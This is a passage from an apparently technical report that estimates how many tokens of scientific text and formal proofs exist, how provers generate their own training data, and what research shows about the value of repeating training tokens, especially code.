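The low total below includes only text with a clear open licence. The middle total includes text researchers have already collected, whatever its licence, but excludes the humanities and social sciences. The high total replaces the collected papers with the estimate for every work in OpenAlex.

| Kind of text | Low (billion tokens) | Collected (billion tokens) | High (billion tokens) |
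|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 87 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Books, including textbooks | 4 | 103 | 103 |
| Mathematical web pages | 5 | 264 | 264 |
| Total | 96 | 567 | 1,967 |

The high total covers papers in every subject and language, so a corpus limited to English science would be considerably smaller. The total includes no separate estimate for unscanned books or closed websites.

The sources also overlap. Nemotron-CC-Math, for example, includes pages from the open-access publisher Hindawi, whose papers also appear in other collections. Langlais and colleagues point out that web crawls mostly pick up the abstracts of scientific papers and miss the full PDFs, so the overlap is probably modest.

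## Formal proofs: human libraries and machine-written additions

Formal proofs are by far the smallest part of a restricted corpus. People have written roughly 200 million tokens of them, about 1/25,000 of the amount of code in the training version of The Stack v3. AI systems added more than a billion tokens in 2026 and could write far more. However, the length of a machine-written proof does not reliably indicate how much mathematics it contains.

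Formal languages such as Lean and Isabelle require authors to justify even obvious steps. To show that x + 3 is less than 5 whenever x is less than 2, a textbook author might just write "add 3 to both sides". A Lean author names an earlier theorem that permits this step, and Lean confirms that it applies. That theorem needs a formal proof too, so mathematicians have built large shared libraries of basic results.

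### Libraries written by people

The largest library is the Archive of Formal Proofs, which collects work in Isabelle. Its *Statistics* page lists 1,024 entries by 607 authors, with about 325,400 lemmas in 5.4 million lines. About half of the entries verify particular algorithms, so Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Growing Mathlib* that the older Mizar library, at 3.7 million lines, may contain more mathematics.

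Mathlib, the main library for Lean, had 2.36 million lines when Asher and Pellegrino (2026) measured it for *Lean Census*, up from 1.9 million in 2025. It contained 254,173 theorems, definitions and similar declarations that an author wrote. Many of the lines are comments or blank. In *2 million*, a 2025 discussion that van Doorn started, another user counted about 1.25 million lines of code in a total of 1.93 million.

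The sizes of the Rocq and Metamath libraries are less certain. Baanen and colleagues give 150,000 lines for Rocq's best-known mathematical library, but Rocq users have written much else. Huch (2025), in *Size of lean/mathlib*, lists Rocq, Metamath, ACL2, HOL4 and PVS among the systems with more than a million non-empty lines. David Wheeler, answering Huch's question in *Size of Metamath/set.mm*, counted 45,488 proofs in the main Metamath database and 14,462 in the next largest.

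There is no standard rate for converting lines of proof into tokens, but *Lean Census*, which splits the source code into names and symbols, allows a rough estimate. Its compression figures imply about 27 of these in an average Mathlib proof, and a typical statement has a little over 30. At 60 per declaration, Mathlib has about 15 million, or 6.5 per line. A language model's tokenizer splits a long name such as "Nat.add_lt_add_right" into several tokens, and comments add more. The table therefore assumes 15 tokens per line, though the true figure could be between 10 and 20.

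| Library | Lines | Tokens at 15 per line |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of Formal Proofs (Isabelle) | 5.4 million | 81 million |
| Mizar | 3.7 million | 56 million |
| Mathlib (Lean) | 2.4 million | 35 million |
| Rocq | over 1 million | over 15 million |
| Metamath | over 1 million | over 15 million |
| Total | over 13.5 million | over 200 million |

Even if the true total were five times as large, it would be 1 billion tokens, compared with 567 billion for the scientific and mathematical text that researchers have collected. Some of the formal text is also on GitHub, so the code count probably already includes it.

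### How provers write their own training text

A *prover* is an AI system that searches for formal proofs. Because human libraries are small, developers have provers generate much of their own training data. Developers start with problems in ordinary mathematical language, which are far more plentiful than formal theorems, and have a model translate them into formal statements (*autoformalisation*).

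The prover then attempts each statement many times, and the developers train it on the proofs that pass the checker. The improved prover can solve some statements that the previous version could not, and those new proofs are used in the next round of training. Some systems also try to prove the negation of each statement, so even a false translation can produce a usable proof.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof made this method famous in 2024, when it and a separate geometry system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A version of Gemini, the company's general model, had translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, most of them alternative translations of the same problems. For the hardest olympiad problems, AlphaProof also generated variants of each problem and trained on them before trying again.

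To train Goedel-Prover, an open system from February 2025, its developers translated competition and textbook problems into 1.64 million formal statements. Successive versions of the prover found proofs for more than 800,000 of them, which is about half the statements and three times the number of items in Mathlib. A model trained on these proofs solved 57.6% of a standard set of competition problems with 32 attempts at each, compared with 50.0% for the best earlier open prover.

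The second version of Goedel-Prover reached 88.1% in August 2025. Its developers generated increasingly hard problems and taught the model to correct its proofs using the checker's error messages. They also started from a newer general model, so the extra proofs explain only part of the gain.

A prover learns little from a statement it can always prove, and it cannot prove one that is far too hard. The useful statements lie between these extremes, and which ones are useful changes as the prover improves. Developers therefore need a continuing supply of new problems at the right level of difficulty.

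Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, also combines a general model with training on checked proofs. ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025) describes Axiom's prover as a foundation model trained further on Lean by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The prover scored 120 out of 120 on the December 2025 Putnam exam, an undergraduate mathematics competition where the best human scored 110.

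Other developers now skip the specialised training. *Ax-Prover* (2025) argues for giving a general model access to Lean's tools, partly because the model can still use other software and discuss the work with people. The Fermat proof of 2026 came from a general model of this kind.

### The large proofs of 2026

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean code people wrote for the proof was the one-line statement of the goal, though the agents adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. The proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. About a fifth of its 13 million lines are automatically generated boilerplate.

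In October, Axiom finished a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the groups mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

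Both projects formalised mathematics that people had already proved. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was new. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it in November as 17.4 million lines of Lean. Five days later, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted a far shorter version.

| Machine-written proof | Lines | Tokens at 15 per line |
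|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 195 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 650 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, original | 17.4 million | 260 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact | 113,000 | 1.7 million |

Other projects aim to build whole libraries instead of proving single theorems. Asher and Pellegrino measured four AI-written libraries with a total of 10.9 million lines, 6.5 million of them in the largest, Tau Ceti. Together with the three large proofs, these libraries contain about 84 million lines, or 1.3 billion tokens, six times the human total. In 2025, *The Shape of Math To Come* argued that Mathlib would have to grow from 2 million lines to 100 million and beyond. AI systems wrote nearly that amount within a year, although Anthropic says its Fermat proof is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

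Human and machine-written formal text together comes to about 1.5 billion tokens, less than a 3,000th of The Stack v3. A strict licence rule would also exclude some of it. The site *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, which maps the original files, notes that the archive holding them has no declared licence.

Machine-written proofs also take a lot of compute to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents generated about six billion tokens, roughly 30 for every token of the finished proof. Since generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, writing the proof took about ten times as much compute as training a model of the same size on it once. The agents used further compute to read files and one another's work.

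At the same rate, producing half a trillion tokens, which would match the strict count of permissively licensed code, would take about 2,600 projects of this size and 15 trillion generated tokens. A large developer might be able to afford that, and costs will probably fall. It is much less clear whether the resulting text would be as valuable as half a trillion tokens of other text.

### Length and mathematical content

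A token count can be a poor guide to how much mathematics a text contains, as the two versions of the Riemann proof show. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked both and found that they prove identical statements. The compact version has about 76,000 lines of code, or 113,000 with comments and blank lines. Counting all lines, the original is about 150 times as long.

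According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original proof. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by automatically deleting everything the final theorems did not use, but they could remove at most 8%, and their reduced version never compiled.

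The original proof therefore used almost every line, yet Anthropic's team could rewrite it in less than a hundredth of the space. A check for unused code would not have shown how much shorter the proof could be.

Removing near-duplicates might not help much either, because a proof can be needlessly long without repeating text word for word. Asher and Pellegrino found that repeated text made up only 0 to 2% of the proofs in the four AI-written libraries, though they did not measure the Riemann proof.

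The original may still contain some mathematics that the compact version omits, such as more general theorems or a different route to the same result. A model might also learn more easily from small, explicit steps than from dense ones. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on each version and comparing how well the copies prove unrelated theorems. But the original seems very unlikely to be 150 times as useful for training.

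A machine-written Lean proof of the Odd Order theorem, an important step in the classification of finite simple groups, is about 15 times as long as the human-written proof in Rocq. *FormaTheoria* (2026) cautions that the comparison is not entirely fair. The human authors relied on a Rocq library that they and others had developed largely for this proof, and a line of Lean does not express the same amount as a line of Rocq.

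The same mathematics can be written at different lengths. Lean can export Mathlib in a format that adds no theorems but spells out the steps its automation normally fills in. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the exported library has 112.1 million lines and takes up 5.9 gigabytes. At 3.3 bytes per token, that is about 1.8 billion tokens, roughly 50 times as many as in the source code and more than in all the machine-written proofs above.

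These differences make it almost impossible to predict how many tokens autoformalisation could add. At 16,000 tokens per article, the 500 articles behind the classification of finite simple groups hold about 8 million tokens, so Axiom's proof is roughly 80 times as long as its sources. The mathematics papers in Darwin-Science hold about 25 billion tokens. Expanding them by the same factor would give 2 trillion tokens of Lean, but a rewrite that shortened the result by a factor of 150 would leave only 13 billion. Later projects could also reuse earlier formalisations, which should make their proofs shorter.

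### What the checker cannot judge

Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, calls the Anthropic proof a big step towards automatic formalisation of the modern mathematical literature. If he is right, developers will be able to turn much of that literature into machine-checked text and then add new theorems. Computers can produce an unlimited number of valid theorems, but a training set needs other qualities besides validity.

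A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) used software to establish that the proof was valid and proved Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. People had to establish that this version stated the hypothesis correctly, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully. Nobody can give the same scrutiny to each of the 80 million statements that AlphaProof used.

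A model can mistranslate a problem into a formal statement whose assumptions contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from such assumptions, so the prover gets credit for a valid proof that teaches it almost nothing. During the Fermat project, Claude noticed that one statement might be true for some values only because nothing could satisfy its assumptions.

Such errors matter less inside a large proof. The checker will not accept a proof of a false lemma, and only the final theorem has to match the intended mathematics. Claude agents also usually reviewed statements before others tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. Separate training problems have no final theorem to expose bad translations. But a valid proof of the wrong statement is still correct reasoning, so mistranslation mainly wastes compute and weakens the link between formal and ordinary mathematics.

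Formalising published work can also correct it. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, who led Axiom's project, found an issue in a published argument for one part of the classification and had to use a different argument. In such cases the formal version contains mathematics that its sources lack.

It is harder to say whether machine-written theorems are varied or interesting. One rough sign is how often other proofs use them. In Atlas, an AI-written library from Meta, 61% of the text belongs to declarations that the library uses exactly once, compared with 31% in Mathlib. In the four AI-written libraries, 14 to 37% of declarations are private, which prevents other files from using them, compared with 1 to 4% in the human-written libraries.

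The text of Atlas is also more predictable than Mathlib's. After compression, a name or symbol in its proofs takes up 7.3 bits on average, compared with 12.3 in Mathlib. Library size affects this measure, but the proofs in two much smaller human-written libraries still take more than those in Atlas, at 8.6 and 9.3 bits. AI-written libraries differ a lot, since Tau Ceti is close to Mathlib at 11.3 bits.

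Asher and Pellegrino warn against attributing all of these differences to AI authorship. Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs also has long proofs with many intermediate claims, like those in the AI-written libraries. They studied how well the libraries are organised, not how useful they are for training. A long proof that states each intermediate fact may be awkward for a mathematician to reuse but easier for a model to learn from.

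Human-written libraries also contain plenty of dull material. In the discussion Huch started about Mathlib's size, users agreed that many of its theorems would never appear in a textbook. These theorems make later proofs easier to write, a benefit that a count of interesting results would not measure.

### Provers without a general model

Most of these methods depend on a model that was trained on general human text. Goedel-Prover and Axiom's prover started from general models, and Claude is itself a general model. A developer who wants to avoid general text altogether has much less evidence to rely on.

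There are far too few human-written formal proofs to train a large model on them alone. At 20 tokens per parameter, their 200 million tokens would suit a model with only 10 million parameters. Adding the machine-written proofs would raise that to about 75 million parameters, which is still tiny by current standards.

AlphaProof is the most encouraging example for a restricted corpus. Google DeepMind first trained its proving network, which has about 3 billion parameters, on roughly 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and enough such text exists to repeat this stage. The network then trained on human proofs from Mathlib before starting the cycle of attempts and checks. It needed little general prose, but the system still relied on a general model, Gemini, to supply the formal statements the network practised on.

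An older experiment supports this. In 2020, Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI trained provers on Metamath after different kinds of pretraining. Pretraining on general web text worked better than no pretraining, but a mixture of mathematics papers, code and mathematical questions and answers worked better still. Their models were small, and current provers attempt much harder problems.

Gabriel Poesia and colleagues went further in 2024 with Minimo, a system that started with only the axioms of a subject and no human proofs or prose. A single model tried to propose hard conjectures that it could still prove, attempted the proofs and learned from the results. It became better at proving theorems from human sources, none of which it had trained on. The researchers tested it only on basic logic, arithmetic and group theory. Their results don't show how much compute the method would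 need to reach research mathematics, or whether it would find the concepts that mathematicians consider important.

A developer could compromise by training on proofs generated by a general model without using the model itself. Formal proofs contain much less about people than ordinary papers or programs do, especially when they have few comments. Jay reports that only one of the 175,187 files in the original Riemann proof contained any comments. The text is almost entirely mathematics, although the choice of theorems and the order of the argument still come from a model trained on human writing.

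## What repeated tokens are worth

A developer who runs short of mathematics, science and code can train on the same text again. The second pass helps almost as much as new text. Later passes help less, and enough of them make the model worse. How soon this happens depends on the number of unique tokens per parameter, the kind of text and the training method. Repetition seems to do harm sooner with code, the largest part of a restricted corpus, than with prose.

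### The effective-data formula

In an experiment first published in 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues fixed the size of a model and its number of training tokens, then varied how many of those tokens were unique. The largest model had 8.7 billion parameters and trained on 178 billion tokens. With 44 billion unique tokens, each seen four times, its loss was just 0.5% higher than with 178 billion unique tokens.

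To extend this result to other cases, they assumed that a model learns a fixed share of the information in a token each time it sees it. Every repeat is then worth a constant fraction of the one before. Adding up all the passes gives approximately

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(epochs − 1)/R*)).

D′ is the effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would be as useful as all the training tokens, repeats included. The constant R* sets how slowly repeats lose their value. The team replaced D with D′ in the Chinchilla law and discounted parameters in the same way once a model is larger than its unique tokens can support.

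A fit to 182 training runs gave R* ≈ 15.4. With that value, training for four epochs on a corpus of 100 billion unique tokens is as useful as training on 373 billion fresh tokens, and 16 epochs are as useful as about 1.06 trillion. No number of epochs is as useful as 1.64 trillion fresh tokens. The formula supports the common advice that about four epochs are almost as good as the same amount of fresh data, and it also implies that further repetition is worthwhile up to about 16 epochs.

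### Repetition in Galactica and StarCoder2

Galactica, built at Meta AI by Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), is probably the closest existing model to one trained on a restricted corpus. Its training corpus contained 106 billion tokens. Papers supplied 83% of the text and code 7%. Most of the rest came from reference works and scientific databases, and only 1% came from filtered web pages.

The team trained five models, with 125 million to 120 billion parameters, for 450 billion tokens, or about 4.25 epochs. Loss on unseen text fell over the first four epochs at every size. In the largest model, it rose for every kind of source at the start of the fifth epoch, and the team stopped training there. On 57 mostly non-scientific tasks, the models showed no sign of harm from the repetition.

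Taylor and colleagues suspected that repeating the corpus helped either because they had selected it carefully or because a model learns more per token from scientific text, but they did not test these explanations. They also did not train a comparison model on fresh tokens, so their results show that repetition helped but not how much worse it was than new text.

Muennighoff and colleagues think the Galactica team stopped too early. In their own runs, loss sometimes jumped at the start of an epoch and then kept falling. By their formula, a model with 40 billion parameters trained for 12.75 epochs would have used the compute better. Later work on repetition suggests that this is too many epochs.

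The BigCode project trained its StarCoder2 models, released in 2024, on code and related text, and followed the advice to repeat data about four or five times (Lozhkov et al.).

| Model | Training tokens | Epochs | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, 3 billion parameters | 3.1 trillion | 5.0 | about 1,030 |
| StarCoder2, 7 billion parameters | 3.5 trillion | 5.3 | 500 |
| StarCoder2, 15 billion parameters | 4.1 trillion | 4.5 | about 270 |

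The largest of these models solved 46.3% of a standard set of Python problems, nearly as many as the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama (48.2%). So a developer can repeat code four or five times and still get a competitive model. As with Galactica, though, these models were not compared with models trained on fresh tokens.

### When further passes do harm

In the effective-data formula, D′ rises with every epoch, so the formula never predicts a higher loss for a repeated run than for a single pass over the same text.

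The loss in real runs can end much higher. In an extreme example from *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), a model with 336 million parameters was trained on only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its loss on unseen text was lowest, at 4.89, after about five epochs and had risen to 7.61 after 32.

Lovelace and colleagues therefore separated the benefit of repetition from the harm. They count every training token in full, as if it were fresh, and then add a penalty for overfitting:

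L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

R is the number of extra epochs, so four epochs give R = 3. P is a constant, about 0.023 in the main experiments. N/U is the number of parameters per unique token, and the higher it is, the more easily the model can memorise its training text.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 tokens per parameter. With four epochs, the corpus holds 5 unique tokens per parameter, and the penalty is 0.023 × 3/5, or about 0.014. With 16 epochs, it holds 1.25, and the penalty is 0.023 × 15/1.25, or about 0.28. The penalty is 20 times as large because the number of repeats rises fivefold, from 3 to 15, while the corpus shrinks to a quarter of its size. For comparison, Chinchilla's limited size and limited training together add only about 0.16 to its loss.

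This formula explained 95% of the variation in loss among the team's repeated runs, while the effective-data formula explained 58%. A version with four fitted constants explained more than 99%. In that version, each extra epoch does more damage than the last.

A formula can fit past runs well and still lead to poor choices for new ones, so the team also tested the laws on new runs. For three combinations of unique tokens and compute, they calculated the best model size and number of epochs under each law, then trained those models. The table shows each model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

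| Unique tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Chinchilla law | Effective-data formula | Penalty formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 25.3 (280 million parameters, 12 epochs) | 23.9 (500 million, 7 epochs) | 22.9 (700 million, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 19.0 (390 million, 8 epochs) | 18.7 (550 million, 6 epochs) | 18.5 (700 million, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 20.4 (700 million, 10 epochs) | 19.3 (950 million, 7 epochs) | 17.7 (2.2 billion, 3 epochs) |

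The four-constant version of the penalty formula gave the best model each time. The last two rows both use the same 500 million unique tokens, but the last uses twice the compute. A developer who followed the Chinchilla law or the effective-data formula would have trained a worse model with the doubled compute than with the original amount.

### Measuring the value of a repeat directly

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided relying on a fitted law. They trained each model size for one epoch on different amounts of text, which gave a curve of loss against fresh tokens. For every repeated run, they then looked up the number of fresh tokens, U_eq, that would have produced the same loss. They define the value of a repeated token as

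(U_eq − U) / (D − U).

The value of a repeated token is the gain from repetition, measured in fresh tokens, divided by the number of repeated tokens. It is 1 if repeats are as good as fresh text and 0 if they are useless. In one run, a model with 59 million parameters saw 25 billion unique tokens twice and did as well as it would have with 46.2 billion fresh ones. The 25 billion repeated tokens were therefore worth 21.2 billion fresh ones, or 0.85 each. This estimate is rough, because by that stage even fresh text lowers the loss very slowly.

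Most of their results come from web text and models with 23 to 361 million parameters, trained on 5 to 300 tokens per parameter for up to 16 epochs. At every ratio of tokens to parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. Over eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 new tokens at 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or less at 5 tokens per parameter.

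The excess loss depended almost entirely on one quantity:

z = (R − 1) × N/U

Here R is the total number of epochs, including the first, so R − 1 is the number of extra epochs. Lovelace and colleagues multiply this same combination by P. In bits per byte, a measure of loss that does not depend on the tokenizer, the excess loss was about 0.02 × z^1.07, nearly proportional to z.

The runs also confirmed that repetition can make a model worse. For 80 of the repeated runs, Chai and Xiong had a one-epoch run of the same model on the same unique tokens. The repeated run ended with the higher loss in 21 of these 80 pairs.

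They call the number of epochs at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one the *critical epoch count*. It follows approximately

critical epoch count ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24.

The count rises with tokens per parameter because, at the same number of epochs, more training tokens means more unique tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, four epochs leave 5 unique tokens per parameter, and z is 0.6. At 150 tokens per parameter, four epochs leave 37.5, and z is 0.08. The count rises much more slowly than z falls because fresh text also becomes less useful as tokens per parameter increase, so a given amount of harm cancels more of the benefit.

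*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through a mathematical analysis of linear regression, a far simpler kind of model. It shows that the value of repetition depends on the size of the dataset as well as the number of epochs.

Two epochs are safe according to all of these results, and four usually are at ordinary ratios. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports that loss was still falling after four epochs at every model size, with 12.5 unique tokens per parameter.

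### Larger models and the same text

Researchers have often reported that larger models tolerate less repetition. According to the formula for z, this is true when the model grows but the number of unique tokens stays the same, because z then grows with the model. If the number of unique tokens grows in proportion to the model, z hardly changes.

Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion unique tokens. The number of epochs that gave the lowest loss fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. The larger models also got worse faster after that point. After 32 epochs, the largest model had a much higher loss than after one epoch, while three models with 14 to 59 million parameters showed no clear rise even after 64.

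In the other experiment, every model had 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. The best number of epochs on web text stayed near four, even though the largest model was more than 50 times the size of the smallest.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, found the same problem in a different way. They drew training documents at random from a fixed pool and trained increasingly large models, each on the compute-optimal number of tokens. The small models did about as well as they would have with unlimited text, but the penalty for using a limited pool grew rapidly with model size. A developer who tested a limited corpus on small models would therefore have overestimated how well a large model would do.

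A developer with a restricted corpus will usually be in this position, because training a larger model does not increase the supply of unique tokens. Galactica fits the pattern, since all five models used the same 106 billion unique tokens and only the largest began to overfit. That model had 3.75 training tokens per parameter, just below the tested range, and the formula gives it a critical count of about 3.7 epochs. The next largest had 15 tokens per parameter and a critical count of about 5.2, so its 4.25 epochs were within the limit.

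Muennighoff and colleagues proposed an alternative for Galactica that would use 12.75 epochs. The same formula gives this alternative a critical count of about 6.3, or about half that number.

### How to spend extra compute on a fixed corpus

A developer who has used all the available text and then gets more compute can train a larger model, train for more epochs, or do both. The three teams give different advice.

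Muennighoff and colleagues would increase both epochs and model size, but epochs slightly faster. To test this, they trained two models on the same 25 billion unique tokens, using 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP for each. A model with 6.3 billion parameters, trained for 9.7 epochs, reached a loss of 2.359. One with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for 7.1 epochs as the Chinchilla law suggests, reached 2.376.

Above a certain compute budget, Lovelace and colleagues instead advise training a larger model for fewer epochs. They trace the disagreement to the constants that Muennighoff's team took from earlier experiments by Hoffmann's team. With those constants, the Chinchilla law explained only 71% of the variation in loss among the runs without repetition, which it should fit well. After Lovelace's team refitted the constants, the law explained 99%, and the effective-data formula also favoured larger models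 and fewer epochs.

The reanalysis weakens the case for the earlier formula but does not change the result of the 25-billion-token test, which used far more compute than any run by Lovelace's team. However, the difference in loss in that test was less than 1%, and the comparison included no model larger than 8.7 billion parameters.

According to Chai and Xiong, model size and epochs should grow together, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute, while tokens per parameter stay near 20. This works only up to a limit close to the critical epoch count. For 500 million unique tokens, they estimate that loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Their fitted formula predicts that any compute beyond that point will raise the loss.

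Experiments by Lovelace's team show that this limit is not absolute. They also used 500 million unique tokens, and the loss kept falling as they increased model size up to 2.2 billion parameters, with the largest model trained for three epochs. That model was trained on less than one token per parameter, whereas Chai and Xiong's main experiments started at five. Chai and Xiong accept that larger models may bring further gains in that range, and in some of their other runs the best model size grew faster than the number of epochs.

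How a developer divides up the compute matters little until the text is nearly exhausted. Chai and Xiong found that a developer who completely ignored the lower value of repeated tokens when dividing it would lose at most 0.002 bits per byte before reaching the limit. Beyond that limit, the evidence favours larger models trained for fewer epochs, although they cost more to run.

### How much the limit depends on the training method

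Some of the numbers above change a great deal with the training set-up. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted their simplest penalty to the runs by Muennighoff's team, P was 0.0029, about an eighth of the value they got from their own runs.

The best number of epochs differs even more. Muennighoff and colleagues found the lowest loss at about 59 epochs when they trained a model of 146 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens. For the same ratio of unique tokens to parameters, the trend in Chai and Xiong's runs on a fixed corpus gives about four epochs.

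This is probably partly because Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay or dropout, another common way to limit memorisation. The critical epoch count is therefore a cautious estimate for a developer who uses such methods. It is also an extrapolation for any large model, since the largest model used to derive the formula had 361 million parameters.

The choice of prose seems to matter much less. Lovelace's team reran their experiments on web pages selected for educational value, and P changed by only 5%. When Muennighoff's team removed duplicates from their web text more thoroughly, the best number of epochs stayed the same.

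### Code passes its best point earlier

Repetition affects code differently from web text, and this matters more for a restricted corpus than any other result on repetition. Chai and Xiong trained seven model sizes, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, separately on web text and on code from GitHub. Every model had 2.5 unique tokens per parameter and trained for up to 12 epochs.

| | Web text | GitHub code |
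|---|---|---|
| Epochs with the lowest loss | 3.7 to 4.4 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| Loss after 12 epochs compared with one (bits per byte) | 0.014 to 0.043 lower | 0.16 to 0.25 higher |

Training on web text for 12 epochs would waste most of the compute but still produce a better model than training for one, whereas 12 epochs on code would produce a worse model than one. The best number of epochs on code fell slowly as the models grew, from 3.1 for the smallest to 2.5 for the largest, while on web text it rose slightly.

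A second experiment suggests that this is related to how predictable the text is. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven kinds of text and measured the *unigram entropy* of each, which is low when a few tokens make up much of the text. Code has the lowest, presumably because brackets, indentation and common keywords appear so often. The loss tended to rise more by the sixteenth epoch on text with lower entropy, with a correlation of −0.89. On code it ended 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while on books it did not rise.

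The gap between a model's loss on unseen text and its loss on training text, a sign of memorisation, also grew fastest for low-entropy sources. One plausible explanation is that a model learns the common patterns of code in the first pass or two, and what remains is mostly particular to each file, such as names and constants. Memorising these does not help with other programs. But the experiment covered only seven sources and one model size, so it can't show that low entropy is the cause.

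Light repetition of code still does little harm. With about 17 unique tokens per parameter, a second epoch brought 98 to 101% of the benefit of fresh text on all five sources tested, including GitHub code and arXiv papers. In another experiment, models with up to 1.2 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, half of them from a subset shown eight times. For the largest model, the excess loss was 0.027 bits per byte on code and 0.022 on web text. The difference between code and web text becomes large only with heavier repetition.

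Galactica was trained for four epochs, which suggests that repeating scientific papers works about as well as repeating web text. Formal proofs may be more like code in this respect. Neither guess has been tested as directly as repetition of GitHub code has.

### A worked example at 20 and 150 tokens per parameter

The table applies the formula for the critical epoch count to a model with 10 billion parameters, once at the usual ratio for prose and once at the high estimate for code from Luo and colleagues.

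| | 20 tokens per parameter | 150 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 200 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Critical epoch count | 5.5 | 9 |
| Unique tokens needed at that count | 36 billion | 167 billion |
| Fresh tokens of equal value | 118 billion | 833 billion |

The last row counts each unique token as one fresh token and each repeated token as half. At 20 tokens per parameter, for example, the 36 billion unique tokens and 164 billion repeated ones are worth 36 + 82 = 118 billion fresh tokens. The formula slightly overstates the count at this ratio, where the measured values were between 4.0 and 5.3 epochs.

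A higher ratio lets the developer repeat the text more often, but not enough to make up for the extra training tokens it requires. Going from 20 to 150 tokens per parameter multiplies the training tokens by 7.5 but the critical count by only 1.6, so the developer needs about 4.6 times as many unique tokens.

The right-hand column is also too optimistic for code, because the formula comes from web text. If code needs 150 tokens per parameter, the formula gives about nine epochs. But at the same ratio, the best number of epochs on GitHub code was roughly 60 to 80% of the number on web text. If the critical count shrinks by the same proportion, it is about 5 to 7 epochs for code at 150 tokens per parameter and about 3 to 4 at 20.

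This adjustment is only a rough guess, because the experiment behind it had 2.5 unique tokens per parameter and at most 30 training tokens per parameter, far below 150. Still, by this estimate, StarCoder2's four and a half to five epochs look reasonable at 270 or more tokens per parameter. Many general models train at similar ratios. In a survey of 257 models, *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* gives a median of 210 tokens per parameter for ordinary models with 10 to 100 billion parameters.

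The high demand for code and its low tolerance for repetition may have the same cause. If much code only repeats familiar patterns, as Luo and colleagues argue, a count of unique tokens overstates how much new material a code corpus contains, and even the first epoch includes a lot of repetition.

Some of this repetition may matter only for larger models. Kazdan and colleagues compared how a document and its translation each change a model's parameters during training. The two changes had little in common in small models but grew more similar in more capable ones, so the translation acted more like a second copy. They studied web text, but the same could happen with two programs that do the same job using different names and structure. Near-deduplication would keep both programs, though a large model might learn little from the second.

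### Different numbers of passes for different sources

A developer can repeat some parts of a corpus more than others. Chinchilla, which people usually describe as a single-epoch model, made 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but only 13% of one pass through the code from GitHub, according to Hoffmann and colleagues. With a restricted corpus, it would make sense to repeat papers and textbooks more often than code.

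Repeats do less harm when they are spread over more text. Chai and Xiong compared two ways of using the same number of unique tokens and repeats. In one, half of the training tokens came from text that the model saw twice. In the other, a third came from text that it saw four times. The loss was slightly higher in the second, by about 0.004 bits per byte, on web text, code and books alike. A developer who repeats only the best tenth of a corpus many times should expect a larger increase in loss.

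The spacing of the repeats matters far more. When Chai and Xiong showed a model the same portion of text several times in a row before moving on, its loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when it went through the whole corpus once per epoch. Changing the order of the portions within each epoch made almost no difference.

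## Training methods that learn more from the same tokens

Several training methods reduce the harm from heavy repetition by making it harder for a model to memorise its training text. Most need extra compute. In experiments on web text, the best methods performed as well as standard training on two to four times as many unique tokens. But nearly all of these experiments used fewer than 2 billion unique tokens, and there is little evidence about code.

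### Strong weight decay

With weight decay, every training step also multiplies each parameter by a number slightly below one. A parameter then keeps its value only if updates from the training text keep restoring it. General patterns, such as the syntax of a loop, appear constantly, but a detail from a single document appears only once per epoch, so the model partly forgets it between appearances.

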